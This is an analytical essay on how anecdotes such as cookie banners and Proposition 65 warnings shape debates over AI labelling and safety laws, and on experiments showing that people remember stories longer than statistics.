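# Compliance Anecdotes and Systematic Evidence in Debates on AI Law

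## What the laws require and what the anecdotes say

Opponents of proposed AI rules often cite three examples from older regulation: the cookie banner, the GDPR pop-up, and the cancer warnings that companies put on ordinary goods to comply with California's Proposition 65. All three come from laws that require companies to tell people something or ask for their consent. Many proposed AI rules would impose similar requirements, such as labeling AI-generated images, so the comparison is easy to make. Whether it is a good comparison depends on what the older laws require and what effects they have had, and the anecdotes leave most of that out.

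The cookie story is roughly that someone opens a web page to check a train time, and a panel covers it, asking permission to store cookies, the small text files that let a website recognize a browser from one page to the next. The visitor clicks "Accept" without reading and meets another panel on the next site. In *Ban Cookie Banners*, the law professor Klonick (2025) compares the panels to the pop-up advertisements of the 1990s and wants Europe to abolish them.

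The "GDPR pop-up" is usually the same panel, blamed on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which has been enforceable since May 2018. Americans tell this anecdote too, because they see the panels on American websites. Klonick explains that large companies found it cheaper to show one panel worldwide than to build a separate one for Europe.

The Proposition 65 story depends on a product that looks harmless. The *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), a rulemaking document from California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which runs the program, includes several real examples. The owner of an electric kettle noticed a cancer warning on it and wanted to know which chemical it referred to. Another consumer phoned a company that sells pet beds. An office manager said that nothing on the bed could cause cancer, but that the company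 had to put the warning "on everything."

The office manager was wrong about the law. So, in part, are the people who blame the banners on the GDPR.

### Two laws behind one banner

The duty to ask about cookies comes from Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), known as the ePrivacy Directive. In 2000, a Dutch member of the European Parliament proposed prohibiting cookies unless the user had explicitly agreed beforehand. The advertising industry, in Klonick's account, lobbied to "save the cookies." The version that passed was a compromise that let websites set cookies as long as they informed users and offered them a right to refuse.

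Since the EU rewrote the article in 2009, a website may store information on a user's device, or read information already there, only if the user "has given his or her consent" after receiving clear and comprehensive information about the purposes. The article covers any storing or reading of information on the device, whether or not the information is personal, and the word "cookie" does not appear in it.

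The consent requirement has two exemptions, one for storage whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication and one for storage that is "strictly necessary" to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. Storage for a shopping cart clearly qualifies under the second, since the site cannot otherwise remember what a customer put in the cart. An advertising network's cookie that tracks the customer across other sites does not qualify, because the shopping service works without it. A website that uses only strictly necessary cookies therefore does not need a consent banner.

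The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from the EU's general data protection law, which was a 1995 directive until the GDPR replaced it in 2018. Directives bind member states to a result but let them write their own statutes, and their rules on cookie consent differed. Britain at first accepted implied consent, while the Netherlands pressed for a stricter opt-in. In 2011 an advisory group of national regulators added that sites had to get consent before setting a cookie. Advertising companies, facing a different rule in each country, settled on a common banner with a prominent notice, a link to a cookie policy and some means of control, and assumed that visitors who stayed on the site had agreed. People were already clicking these banners away years before the GDPR.

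When the GDPR replaced the 1995 directive, its stricter definition of consent also applied to the cookie rule. Consent now has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user has to express it through a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, and banners can no longer treat continued browsing as consent. The GDPR also gave regulators the power to fine a company up to four percent of its global annual revenue, which made a doubtful banner a much greater financial risk.

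"GDPR pop-up" therefore merges a law that makes websites ask with a law that defines a valid answer. The distinction has practical consequences. Repealing the GDPR tomorrow would not remove the duty to ask. Repealing Article 5(3) would remove it, but companies that process personal data for advertising would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, and consent is one of the main ones. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move most of the cookie rule into the GDPR.)

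Neither law prescribes a pop-up banner, an "Accept all" button or a page of toggles. Klonick at one point describes the banner as a mandatory pop-up, but the history in the same article supports the weaker claim that the law required sites to ask and the industry chose how. The industry had few alternatives, because a site that must explain its purposes and get consent before it stores anything has to interrupt the visitor somehow. But the law does not call for a design that steers people toward acceptance, and the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept.

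Some of the annoyance comes from how sites store refusals. Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, point out that a site has to record a refusal in a cookie, or the banner will return on every page. People who delete their cookies after each session, presumably among the more careful users, therefore get the most banners.

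### Proposition 65 and the reason to warn

California voters passed Proposition 65 as a ballot initiative in November 1986. It requires the state to publish a list of chemicals known to cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries, according to the California Assembly's legislative analysis *AB 2577* (2026). A business with ten or more employees may not "knowingly and intentionally" expose anyone to a listed chemical without first giving a "clear and reasonable" warning. The business has twelve months to comply after the state adds a chemical to the list.

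A business must warn about a listed chemical in a product only if the exposure is high enough. For a chemical that causes cancer, the business need not warn if a lifetime of exposure at that level poses no significant risk. For one that harms reproduction, it need not warn if exposure at 1,000 times the level would have no observable effect. For example, if studies find no effect at 10 milligrams a day, the duty to warn starts above 10 micrograms a day.

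To save companies this work, the state has set official thresholds, or "safe harbor levels." OEHHA's *Businesses and Proposition 65* reports more than 300 of them, but most chemicals on the list have none. For those, a company has to warn or do its own calculation, and OEHHA concedes that estimating exposure "can be very complex."

Under the statute, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, a company that is taken to court also has to prove that it calculated correctly and the exposure was low enough. The penalty for failing to warn is up to $2,500 a day for each violation.

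Public prosecutors can sue, and so can private citizens acting in the public interest. A private enforcer must first send the company and the authorities a notice, with a certificate that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts, and then wait 60 days. If no prosecutor takes the case in that time, the enforcer may sue. A successful private enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalty under section 25249.12, which Legalfina's *Section § 25249.10* reproduces with the rest of the act. Private enforcement has become a specialized business, in which about 40 enforcers filed 5,398 notices in 2024, according to the National Law Review.

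The lawyers' fees often matter more than the penalty. In one settlement, the California Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2025-04418* (2025), the company LA Girl agreed to pay a $13,000 penalty and $52,000 in attorney fees and costs over DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic. A quarter of that penalty is $3,250, one-sixteenth of the fees and costs. In another, the California Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2025-02225* (2025), a company agreed to a $6,250 penalty and $20,000 in fees and costs over bags with vinyl parts. It also promised "reformulation or warnings," meaning it could change the material or label it. These two settlements out of thousands show the kind of costs a company has in mind when a notice arrives, but not what a typical settlement costs.

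A company that is unsure whether its product needs a warning can print one anyway, or it can pay for tests, conclude that the exposure is too low to require a warning, and still face a lawsuit in which it has to prove that conclusion. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2017) observed that lawsuits under the act have almost always challenged a decision not to warn and rarely the content of a warning. The act has no penalty for unnecessary warnings, though OEHHA discourages them. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2014) wrote that companies will often warn "out of an abundance of caution" rather than risk a battle of experts at trial.

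A company's third option is to remove the chemical, which it may prefer if it expects a warning to put off customers. Determining whether enough companies have done so to lower people's exposure requires data on chemicals in people's bodies rather than data on labels.

OEHHA has some evidence of needless warnings. Between January 2019 and March 2023, it wrote to 40 businesses to ask what exposure their warnings were for. Most did not identify one that likely needed a warning. Thirty-three of the businesses used a short form of the warning that did not have to name any chemical. OEHHA had created this form for small packages but found it on refrigerators and washing machines. Some warnings concerned chemicals sealed inside a motor, where no customer would touch them.

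The agency and the business lobby agree that companies warn too much but disagree about why. OEHHA blames the short form, because a company can use it without knowing what it is warning about. CalChamber's *Proposed Change to Prop. 65 Warning Rules Will Increase Business Costs* rejects that explanation. Companies' incentives support the lobby's view, at least in part, because a longer label makes a careless warning a bit harder to write but doesn't change the company's odds in court. Products made from 2028 on will need new short-form wording to keep their legal protection, so there will be some chance to find out which explanation is right.

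California also tightened its settlement rules in September 2026, when it enacted a law requiring judges to find that a private settlement serves the public interest before approving it (text in CalMatters, *AB 2577*, 2026). Some earlier settlements had led to neither a warning nor lower exposure. But a settlement that adds a missing warning is presumed to serve the public interest even if the product stays the same, so businesses still have a reason to warn when in doubt.

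### What one pet bed can show

OEHHA printed the pet-bed letter to argue for a better label. Others could use the same letter as a *compliance anecdote*, which is a memorable case of a legal duty producing a pointless or absurd result, told as evidence about regulation in general. Such anecdotes can be true, but the only evidence that this bed was harmless is the word of an office manager who had the law wrong. It is also hard to judge from a product's appearance whether it is harmful. LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of the Proposition 65 notices sent in 2025 alleged exposure to bisphenol S in products such as receipt paper and thermal labels, and few people would have suspected that a receipt was dangerous.

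Even if the bed was harmless, we can't judge how much that matters without the *denominator*, the total number of cases from which the story came. Here that is the number of products on sale in California with a Proposition 65 warning. The pet bed is an exception if one warning in twenty is needless, but a fair picture of the law if fifteen in twenty are, and the letter is equally consistent with both. OEHHA's 40 inquiries are more informative because their total is known, but the agency chose which companies to ask and may have asked a disproportionate number with suspicious labels.

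The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the law. This bed, it seems, would have had no sticker. But the law may also have affected other beds. If another manufacturer replaced a listed chemical in its foam to avoid the warning, that bed has no label to puzzle customers, so nobody tells a story about the missing chemical as they do about a needless warning.

*Systematic evidence* means findings from cases chosen by a stated rule, with a comparison that shows what would have happened otherwise. A researcher could take every tenth pet bed on a list of all those for sale in California, test each for listed chemicals, and check which ones carry a warning. That would supply the denominator. For the counterfactual, the researcher would also need beds that the law had not affected, perhaps from before 1986 or from a market where California has little influence, which are much harder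 to find.

Research on privacy law has the same gap. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 270 technical papers, selected by written criteria, on internet privacy laws; 87 percent of the papers dealt with the GDPR. Of the 160 that measured how companies implemented legal requirements, about a fifth followed changes over time and about a sixth compared jurisdictions. A study that does neither can count violations accurately but provides little evidence of what the web would look like without the law.

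### Three complaints in one story

The person telling the story may be complaining that people ignore the notice, that the law is too burdensome, or that it fails in its aim. Klonick makes all three complaints about cookie banners, arguing that visitors click without understanding, that the banners slow down browsing and waste energy, and that tracking continues by other technical means. It makes sense to combine these complaints in an article that calls for abolition, but each could be true without the others and needs its own evidence.

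The easiest claim to check is that people ignore a notice, because researchers can watch what they do. How much an ignored notice matters depends on the law. The Assembly's analysis describes two purposes for Proposition 65, to inform consumers and to reduce exposure. If shoppers never read the labels, the law fails to inform them. It can still reduce their exposure, because a manufacturer may remove a chemical for fear of a lawsuit or a bad label, even if no shopper would have noticed. Cookie consent depends more on people reading the notice. The GDPR requires informed agreement, so a visitor who accepts without reading has not given it, even if the server records consent. Still, there would be less tracking if enough visitors clicked "Reject" without reading.

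The burden of compliance is a separate matter, and it falls on different people. Companies pay for legal advice, labels and settlements, and CalChamber refers to millions spent on complying with the 2018 warning rules. Website visitors lose seconds of their time. Judging whether a law is too burdensome requires comparing these burdens with what the law achieved. Whether the $65,000 that LA Girl paid was worthwhile depends on how much DEHP customers would otherwise have come into contact with.

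## How the anecdotes enter debates about AI law

By the time the European Union's labeling rules for AI took effect on August 2, 2026, commentators were already comparing the labels to cookie banners. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Companies must also label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no editor has reviewed. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes a voluntary code with practical steps for complying.

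The comparison is not always hostile. *AI's 'Cookie Banner' Moment*, a short notice by the law firm Cooley about a Financial Times article on the new rules, contains no prediction that the labels will fail. Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the firm, had told the newspaper that the AI Act had felt abstract until then, and that consumers would now begin to see labels. Michael Davis, a researcher on information integrity at the University of Technology Sydney, saw the cookie law as an encouraging precedent. He told RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) that Australians might benefit from the EU's labels without a law of their own, since the cookie law had brought detailed consent pop-ups to many websites outside Europe.

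Most people who mention the banner mean it as a warning. Some predict that people will ignore AI labels. Others expect companies to comply in form only, or expect the rule to stay in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. A few conclude that governments should not regulate AI at all.

### People will ignore the notice

FEDMA published *EU AI Labeling rules* (2026) on August 3, the day after the rules took effect. FEDMA is a European trade body for marketers, many of whom use AI to produce content. It argues that a decade of privacy notices and cookie banners left people with "fatigue" instead of better information, and that AI labels could do the same. It wants the EU to revisit the labeling duties and to pursue deceptive content whether a person or a machine made it.

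FEDMA cites no study of banners or labels. Its examples of harmless content that "may" need a label include a resized image and a marketing text run through an AI grammar checker. Both probably fall outside the law. The duty to label text covers text on matters of public interest, which most advertisements don't address, and a separate duty to mark AI output exempts tools that only help with standard editing. FEDMA has a better point when it says that people cannot tell from an "AI-generated" label whether a picture was lightly edited or invented.

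Six months earlier, Irfan (2026) made the same prediction but the opposite recommendation in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, an article for Tech Policy Press. Irfan, who teaches computing at the Wentworth Institute of Technology in Boston, expects people to tune out labels that they see all day. He predicts that by the time a deepfake circulates during an election, viewers will have learned to scroll past the warning. He adds that people may assume anything without a label is authentic. But he writes that "labeling fatigue is not an argument against transparency," and he wants stricter rules.

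Under his proposal, independent testers would measure how many users can explain what a label means and how often the label misleads them about unlabeled content. They would also check whether the label works for people who use screen readers. A label that people did not understand would not count as compliance. Platforms would have to repeat the tests whenever they redesigned their feeds.

FEDMA and Irfan agree about cookie banners but disagree about whether a better label would hold people's attention, so the banner example cannot settle their dispute. Irfan has some evidence on this point from a research review, which found that warning labels on misinformation generally reduce belief in it, depending on the design. This evidence is indirect because a misinformation warning casts doubt on a claim, while an AI label only describes how the content was made.

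Critics can also predict that people will ignore a notice without using an anecdote. In September 2025, Reason's *These 2 Terrible Tech Bills Are on Gavin Newsom's Desk* attacked a California bill that would make social media platforms show minors a health warning filling at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds after three hours of use in a day. The article cited two studies rather than Proposition 65, the obvious local example of a warning that people ignore. One study found that graphic warnings had no effect on whether regular smokers bought cigarettes. In the other, graphic warnings on soda lowered sugary drinks' share of purchases by "only" 3.2 percentage points. The article left out the starting share, 21.4 percent, so a reader could easily miss that the warnings had reduced it by about 15 percent.

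### Companies will comply in form only

Klonick's article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology makes the fullest scholarly case that cookie banners offer a lesson about regulating technology. It does not discuss AI law, so anyone applying the lesson to AI labels must make that connection themselves.

The argument begins with the limits of consent. Klonick cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours. She also cites an experiment in which 98 percent of participants agreed to terms of service that required them to surrender their firstborn child. Both examples concern documents much longer than a banner. If people cannot make the informed choice that a law requires, they click to get past the question. The company then records the click as consent and keeps collecting data, which Klonick calls "performative compliance."

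Klonick then argues that several groups have reasons to leave the law unfixed. Regulators can point to the banners as proof that they have acted on privacy. Companies have already paid to learn the rules and would rather not learn new ones, and users get used to giving in. Reformers have to overcome the objection that a privacy law already exists. In Klonick's view, this is how a failed rule lasted a quarter of a century and blocked better ones.

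A fair reading of Klonick's article is that lawmakers should not give individuals a task they cannot perform and then treat the resulting clicks as protection. She wants to regulate the companies more directly. Her proposals include making companies act in their users' interest and banning real-time bidding, the automated auctions in which advertisers compete to show a particular person an ad. She also favors *browser-level consent*, in which the browser sends one privacy choice to every site. Someone who used the article to argue for leaving AI companies alone would reverse its conclusion.

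The claim that cookie banners block reform is the weakest part of Klonick's argument. The EU adopted the GDPR, a much stronger privacy law, in 2016, seven years after it rewrote the cookie article to require consent. Klonick herself credits the banners with making people more aware of privacy, which she thinks later helped the GDPR and California's privacy act win acceptance. The banners may still have prevented a ban on tracking for advertising, but to show that, she would need evidence that Europe would otherwise have passed one.

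Some of Klonick's figures also need care. She reports that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on cookie banners, an estimate from the company Legiscope. Spread over about 450 million people, that is some 13 seconds a day each, which is irritating but sounds less like a drag on the economy than the total does. She also attributes 11,442 metric tons of carbon dioxide a month to the banners' energy use, but that estimate comes from the Carbolytics project, which measured the traffic that cookies themselves generate. Those emissions therefore come from tracking, and a banner that persuaded more people to refuse cookies would reduce them.

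### The rule will grow, or outlive its purpose

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. While the bill was before the legislature in 2025, OpenAI warned that it could become the "CEQA of AI innovation." Albergotti (2025) reported the warning and largely sympathized with it in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, an opinion column for the news site Semafor.

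The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970, requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it, and to reduce serious harm where they can. In 1972 the state's supreme court held that the act also covered private projects that need a government permit, including a great deal of housing. Opponents of a project can sue by arguing that the study was inadequate, and the lawsuit can delay construction for years even if the builder wins. By 2025 many Californians blamed the act for the state's housing shortage, and that June the legislature exempted most new housing in built-up areas.

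OpenAI inferred that a modest duty to document something can grow into an unintended obstacle. The complaint about cookie banners is nearly the opposite, that a rule changes too little. A critic could hold both views but would need different evidence for each: delayed and abandoned projects for CEQA, and continued tracking for cookie banners.

The comparison also leaves out that CEQA grew through court rulings that extended it and lawsuits by private parties who disliked a project. Under SB 53, by contrast, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and developers do not need the state's approval before they release a model. Proposition 65, which private parties can enforce, resembles CEQA more closely than SB 53 does. Later legislatures could add to SB 53, and Albergotti reports that AI companies opposed the bill mainly because they saw it as a first step toward heavier rules.

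Anthropic, another large AI developer, supported SB 53 because it would formalize what the leading companies already did. If that is right, the bill initially imposed little burden and changed little behavior. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm," a concern similar to Klonick's about form without substance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

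The satire *Brussels 2031* illustrates the idea that a rule can outlive any purpose. It imagines a Europe that produces hundreds of AI strategy documents and almost no AI. A counter on the page shows how many cookie banners Europeans have clicked since the reader opened it. In the last scene, set in 2034, a young engineer in Lisbon opens her laptop, sees a cookie banner and looks for the button to refuse. The narrator says that this takes three screens and that she is protected the entire time.

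The joke depends on the three screens, a practice for which the French regulator fined Google and Facebook. The screens are therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of a law that requires pointless clicks. They also do little to support the satire's larger theme, that paperwork is why Europe trails in AI.

### AI should not be regulated

*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay in Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act together will make Europe miss the largest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. Its evidence includes former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's figure for how much the GDPR adds to companies' data costs, and a conversation in Palo Alto with an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to each child. He told the essay's author that he would stay out of Europe because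 such a product would soon be illegal there.

The essay's own summary of the law does not quite support the entrepreneur. The AI Act classifies educational software of this type as "high-risk", so the company must manage risks, keep records, inform users and provide for human oversight. These duties might well be expensive enough to keep a small company away, but they do not make the product illegal. The Act does ban one feature, the use of AI to infer students' emotions. If the entrepreneur was mistaken, European schools could still lose a useful tool, because a company that wrongly believes its product is banned will stay out of the market.

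The most sweeping statement in the essay comes from Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act at the European Commission. In September 2025 he told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Swiss newspaper, that he now doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all." He was not proposing to leave AI outside the law, and added that it would have been better to close specific legal gaps. He based his doubts on how the Act came about. ChatGPT appeared when EU governments were a week from settling their position on the draft, and lawmakers then hurriedly added rules for general-purpose AI.

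Mazzini's argument depends on knowledge of one law and how its authors wrote it. An argument from the GDPR to AI regulation in general needs more evidence, because the GDPR is one technology law among many and critics choose it for its faults. A fair test would start from a list of technology laws, including those nobody complains about. Silicon Continent discusses only laws it presents as harmful.

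### Vivid examples in favor of regulation

Supporters of AI regulation argue from examples too. In 2024 Tom Kemp, a technology entrepreneur who later headed California's privacy agency, testified for SB 942, a bill to require labels on AI-generated content. *Regulations For Generative AI Should Be Based On Reality, Not Hallucinations*, a Techdirt article by the technology policy writer Alan Kyle, reports that Kemp said Google's chief executive considers AI more profound than the invention of fire. Kemp then held up a pack of gum and said that if the state can require a label on gum, it should require one on AI.

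The gum example is as familiar as the cookie banner, and as selective. Kemp chose a label that people accept, but an opponent could have held up a pet bed with a cancer warning. The importance of AI affects how much a working label would be worth, not whether the label works. Kyle questioned whether it would work, since a user can cut a written notice off the top of an AI-generated text. A gum manufacturer, by contrast, knows the ingredients, and they stay in the gum.

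Legislators removed AI-generated text from the bill's scope before passing it. They kept a requirement that AI companies offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' output, which Kyle had also opposed, arguing that such tools were unreliable. The law took effect on August 2, 2026, a date California chose to match the EU's, according to Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026).

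Other anecdotes involve far more serious events. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires them to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

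The case is well documented because the lawsuit includes records of the conversations. It gives lawmakers a strong reason to ask what chatbots do when a teenager mentions suicide. It is much weaker support for the reminder. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in October 2024 that Sewell already saw a message above every chat saying that the characters' words were made up, and that he knew the chatbot was not a person. An anecdote can show that a harm is real and still be poor evidence for a proposed remedy.

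An anecdote also lacks a denominator. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people, but the estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

### How an example becomes a stock argument

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein, offers an account of how such examples spread. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of an instance. An *availability cascade* occurs when this shortcut reinforces itself. People who hear a public claim can call it to mind more easily, so it seems more plausible to them, and some of them repeat it to others.

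Kuran and Sunstein give two main reasons why people repeat a claim. Some people know little about the subject and treat what others say as information. A legislator who hears from five colleagues that cookie banners prove that privacy law failed may count five separate opinions, even if four of them got the idea from the fifth. Other people have doubts but keep them private to protect their reputations. Few politicians would gain from defending cookie banners at a hearing on AI, and if they stay silent, the next listener hears no objection. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs," who start or feed a cascade on purpose. Both trade associations and campaigns for tougher rules can play that role.

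One of their main cases was Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. They argued that alarm about it in the late 1970s went far beyond what the evidence on residents' health supported, and that this alarm helped produce an expensive federal cleanup law. They worried mainly about public pressure for too much regulation, but they recognized that cascades can also make people underestimate a risk. The same process could therefore create pressure against regulation.

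The theory fits the cookie banner only in part. Most Americans knew Love Canal from the news, whereas nearly every European has clicked on a banner and can find it annoying without a cascade. But people cannot see from the banner which law requires it or whether tracking has fallen, so they rely on what others say. The mistaken belief that the GDPR created the banners may have spread this way. *Brussels 2031* ends with a second counter, which starts on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR became enforceable. Still, banners changed noticeably in 2018, and many people could have made this mistake on their own.

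Nobody appears to have counted how often cookie banners, Proposition 65 or CEQA come up in debates about AI law. Collecting quotations would not measure this, because a search for "cookie banner" finds the people who used the phrase and misses everyone who opposed the same rule for other reasons. A researcher could instead take every written response to one consultation on an AI law, or every witness at a set of hearings, and record which examples each used and what they inferred from them. This would show what share of respondents or witnesses used each example. To detect a cascade, the researcher would also need to trace who had heard the example from whom, since a hundred people who copied one another would leave much the same quotations as a hundred who each drew on their own experience.

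It is also impossible to tell from quotations whether an example persuaded anyone. SB 53 became law within weeks of OpenAI's warning about CEQA, so the comparison did not stop the bill, but it may have led someone to soften a clause or reassured a legislator who already meant to vote no.

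## Experiments on how stories and statistics change minds

Researchers can test whether an example persuades people by randomly assigning them to receive either a story or a statistic, then comparing what the two groups believe. Economists and political scientists have run many such experiments, first on the public and more recently on elected officials. Hardly any concern technology law, so applying their results to cookie banners and AI bills takes some guesswork.

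### What people remember the next day

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people to judge imaginary products, such as a restaurant. Each product had a number of reviews, and participants guessed how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. The researchers told them that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50 percent.

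Every participant saw three products. For one they got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they got a story about a single review. In one story, a man gets stale raw fish and a rude waiter, and leaves the restaurant swearing never to return. For the remaining product they got no information. They guessed immediately and again a day later, and a more accurate guess gave them a better chance of winning $30. They knew from the start that the information would still matter the next day, so they had a reason to remember it.

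Asking participants to guess twice separates persuasion from memory. If stories are more convincing than numbers, the first guess will already reflect that. Participants learned nothing new between the two guesses, so any change in the second guess must come from forgetting.

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, found that statistics lost 73 percent of their effect on beliefs over one day, while stories lost 32 percent. This difference is the *story–statistic gap*. The researchers' own summary, republished by the Japanese research institute RIETI, covers 984 participants. On average, a statistic initially moved their guesses about 20 percentage points and a story about 18. A day later, about 5 points of the statistic's effect remained and about 12 of the story's.

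Because a statistic's effect fades faster than a story's, the story can overtake it within a day. Suppose, with invented starting values, that a legislator's aide hears a statistic and a story about cookie banners on Monday. The statistic shifts her opinion by 20 points in one direction, and the story shifts it by 12 points in the other. By Tuesday the statistic has lost 73 percent of its effect, which leaves 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 points. The story has lost 32 percent, which leaves 12 × 0.68 = 8.2 points. At these rates, a statistic has to start out about two and a half times as strong as a story (0.68 divided by 0.27) to match it a day later. The main experiment stopped after one day, so it doesn't show how the two would compare over the months a bill can spend in a legislature.

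Most of the loss came from people who forgot the information altogether. The researchers asked participants to write down whatever they remembered about each product. Participants could not recall what they had read in 73 percent of cases when it was a statistic, and in 39 percent when it was a story. Among those who correctly remembered the type of information and whether it was favorable, statistics kept about as much of their effect as stories did.

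Graeber and colleagues explain the forgetting by interference, meaning that similar memories make each other harder to recall. The story about Justin's sushi is more distinctive than "4 of 13", which is easy to confuse with other fractions. Consistent with this explanation, the gap widened as the researchers increased the number of products from one to three to six. Interference also affected stories that resembled one another. Participants remembered a statistic longer if they had imagined a typical review while reading it.

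The cookie banner does not fit this account well. Banners look much alike, and few people could describe a particular one they saw last week, so as a story the banner should be easy to forget. But nobody needs to remember it, because the next website shows them another. In the 2024 paper's experiments, people also recalled a story better when its content resembled the prompt. A proposal to put notices on AI-generated content is fairly similar to a cookie banner and probably brings it to mind. People get no such daily reminder of a figure for how many tracking cookies websites set before and after a change in the law.

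Letting a story change one's mind can be reasonable. A description of stale fish is evidence about the kitchen, and so about what other diners will get, though there is no formula for how much it should change a guess. The distortion the experiment reveals is that people forget statistics faster than stories.

Advocates can also have good reasons to prefer an anecdote even when their audience reasons correctly, according to a theoretical model in *Anecdotes or Statistics?* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2026). In the model, everyone responds more strongly to a statistic, but a single case varies more than an average and is therefore more likely to be strikingly favorable. The single case is the better choice if the advocate needs to persuade only a small enough part of the public. The model does not test whether trade associations choose their examples this way.

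### After a story turns out to be irrelevant

Several compliance anecdotes turn out to be inaccurate when someone checks them. The office manager at the pet-bed company was wrong about Proposition 65, and the American entrepreneur with the educational software was wrong about the AI Act. Ideally, a correction would clear up the misunderstanding.

*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people online. Participants estimated what share of analysts had rated each of four invented companies favorably, again starting from 50 percent. For two companies, they learned only whether one randomly chosen analyst thought the company was good or bad. For the other two, they also got the analyst's reasons, such as a glowing paragraph about the leadership team. The researchers then revealed whether the analyst had been talking about this company or a different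 one. If the analyst had been talking about a different company, the information was irrelevant and the estimate should have returned to 50 percent.

After the correction, estimates were still an average of 1.3 points from 50, in the direction of the recommendation, if participants had seen a bare recommendation, and 4.2 points away if it had come with a story. The researchers tried to eliminate this difference of about 3 points by having participants confirm that they had read the correction and, in another version, by telling them before they saw the story that it concerned a different company. Neither did. In a further experiment, people were slightly more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation (41.6 versus 37.6 on a 100-point scale).

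Many participants knew the story had affected them. In two follow-up experiments, most of the excess came from people who said they had used the irrelevant story and apparently could not work out how much to subtract. Those who said they had not used it still moved by about 1 point.

Tone seems to matter more than detail. When the researchers replaced the praise and criticism with neutral facts, such as that the company had offices in several locations, estimates moved 1.7 points after a story and 0.8 after a bare recommendation. That difference could be due to chance, but its margin of error extends up to 2.4 points, which is as large as the effect of the opinionated stories in the same written format. A neutral story may therefore also leave a small effect.

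The bare recommendation in this experiment was one analyst's opinion, so the comparison shows what vivid detail adds to a single case, not how a story compares with an actual statistic. The shift was also small, at four points on a 100-point scale. But it came from a generic paragraph about a company nobody had heard of, and a story that people care about might leave a larger shift.

Compliance anecdotes are never neutral in tone, since their point is that the law is absurd. They are also harder to correct than the stories in the experiment, where "This was about a different company" cancels the whole story. Explaining that the ePrivacy Directive, not the GDPR, makes websites ask about cookies corrects only one detail, and the listener still has to deal with the banner and finds it annoying.

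### Trivial stories and serious ones

Researchers disagreed for decades about whether stories or statistics persuade more. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that it depends on how emotionally involved the audience is. Stories persuade more when an issue involves a severe threat, concerns health or affects the listener personally, and statistics persuade more in the opposite cases.

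The first two tests favor statistics in the case of a cookie banner, which threatens nobody and has no bearing on health. But the banner affects the listener personally, several times a day, which favors the story. Neither kind of evidence may have much of an advantage at first, in which case the story would gain one later because people forget statistics faster. Proposition 65 is also mixed. Cancer is a serious threat to health, but the pet-bed story works by making the danger look silly.

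The anecdotes in favor of regulation can be much more serious. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, died after months of talking to a chatbot, so his story involves both health and severe harm. If the pattern in those 61 papers holds, a statistic would be less persuasive against his story than against one about a banner.

In an Italian experiment reported in *Emotions, Beliefs, and Policy Views*, Manzoni, Murard and colleagues had 12,000 adults read a newspaper article about either a food festival or a crime committed by an immigrant. The crime was a rape, a murder or the theft of a handbag. Some participants also received official statistics on immigration and crime. The articles about rape and murder increased support for stricter immigration policy, while the article about the handbag theft had a smaller effect or none.

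Statistics on their own made participants less hostile to immigration, because many had overestimated how much crime immigrants commit. When the statistics came with a violent story, participants learned the figures almost as accurately, but their opinions on policy were as hostile as if they had read only the story.

A cookie banner is closer in seriousness to the stolen handbag than to the murder, so statistics about tracking should have some chance of countering its effect on opinion. The comparison is loose, because the Italian participants read about one theft once, whereas Europeans have been clicking on banners for over a decade. That repeated irritation may influence people more than reading about a single petty crime.

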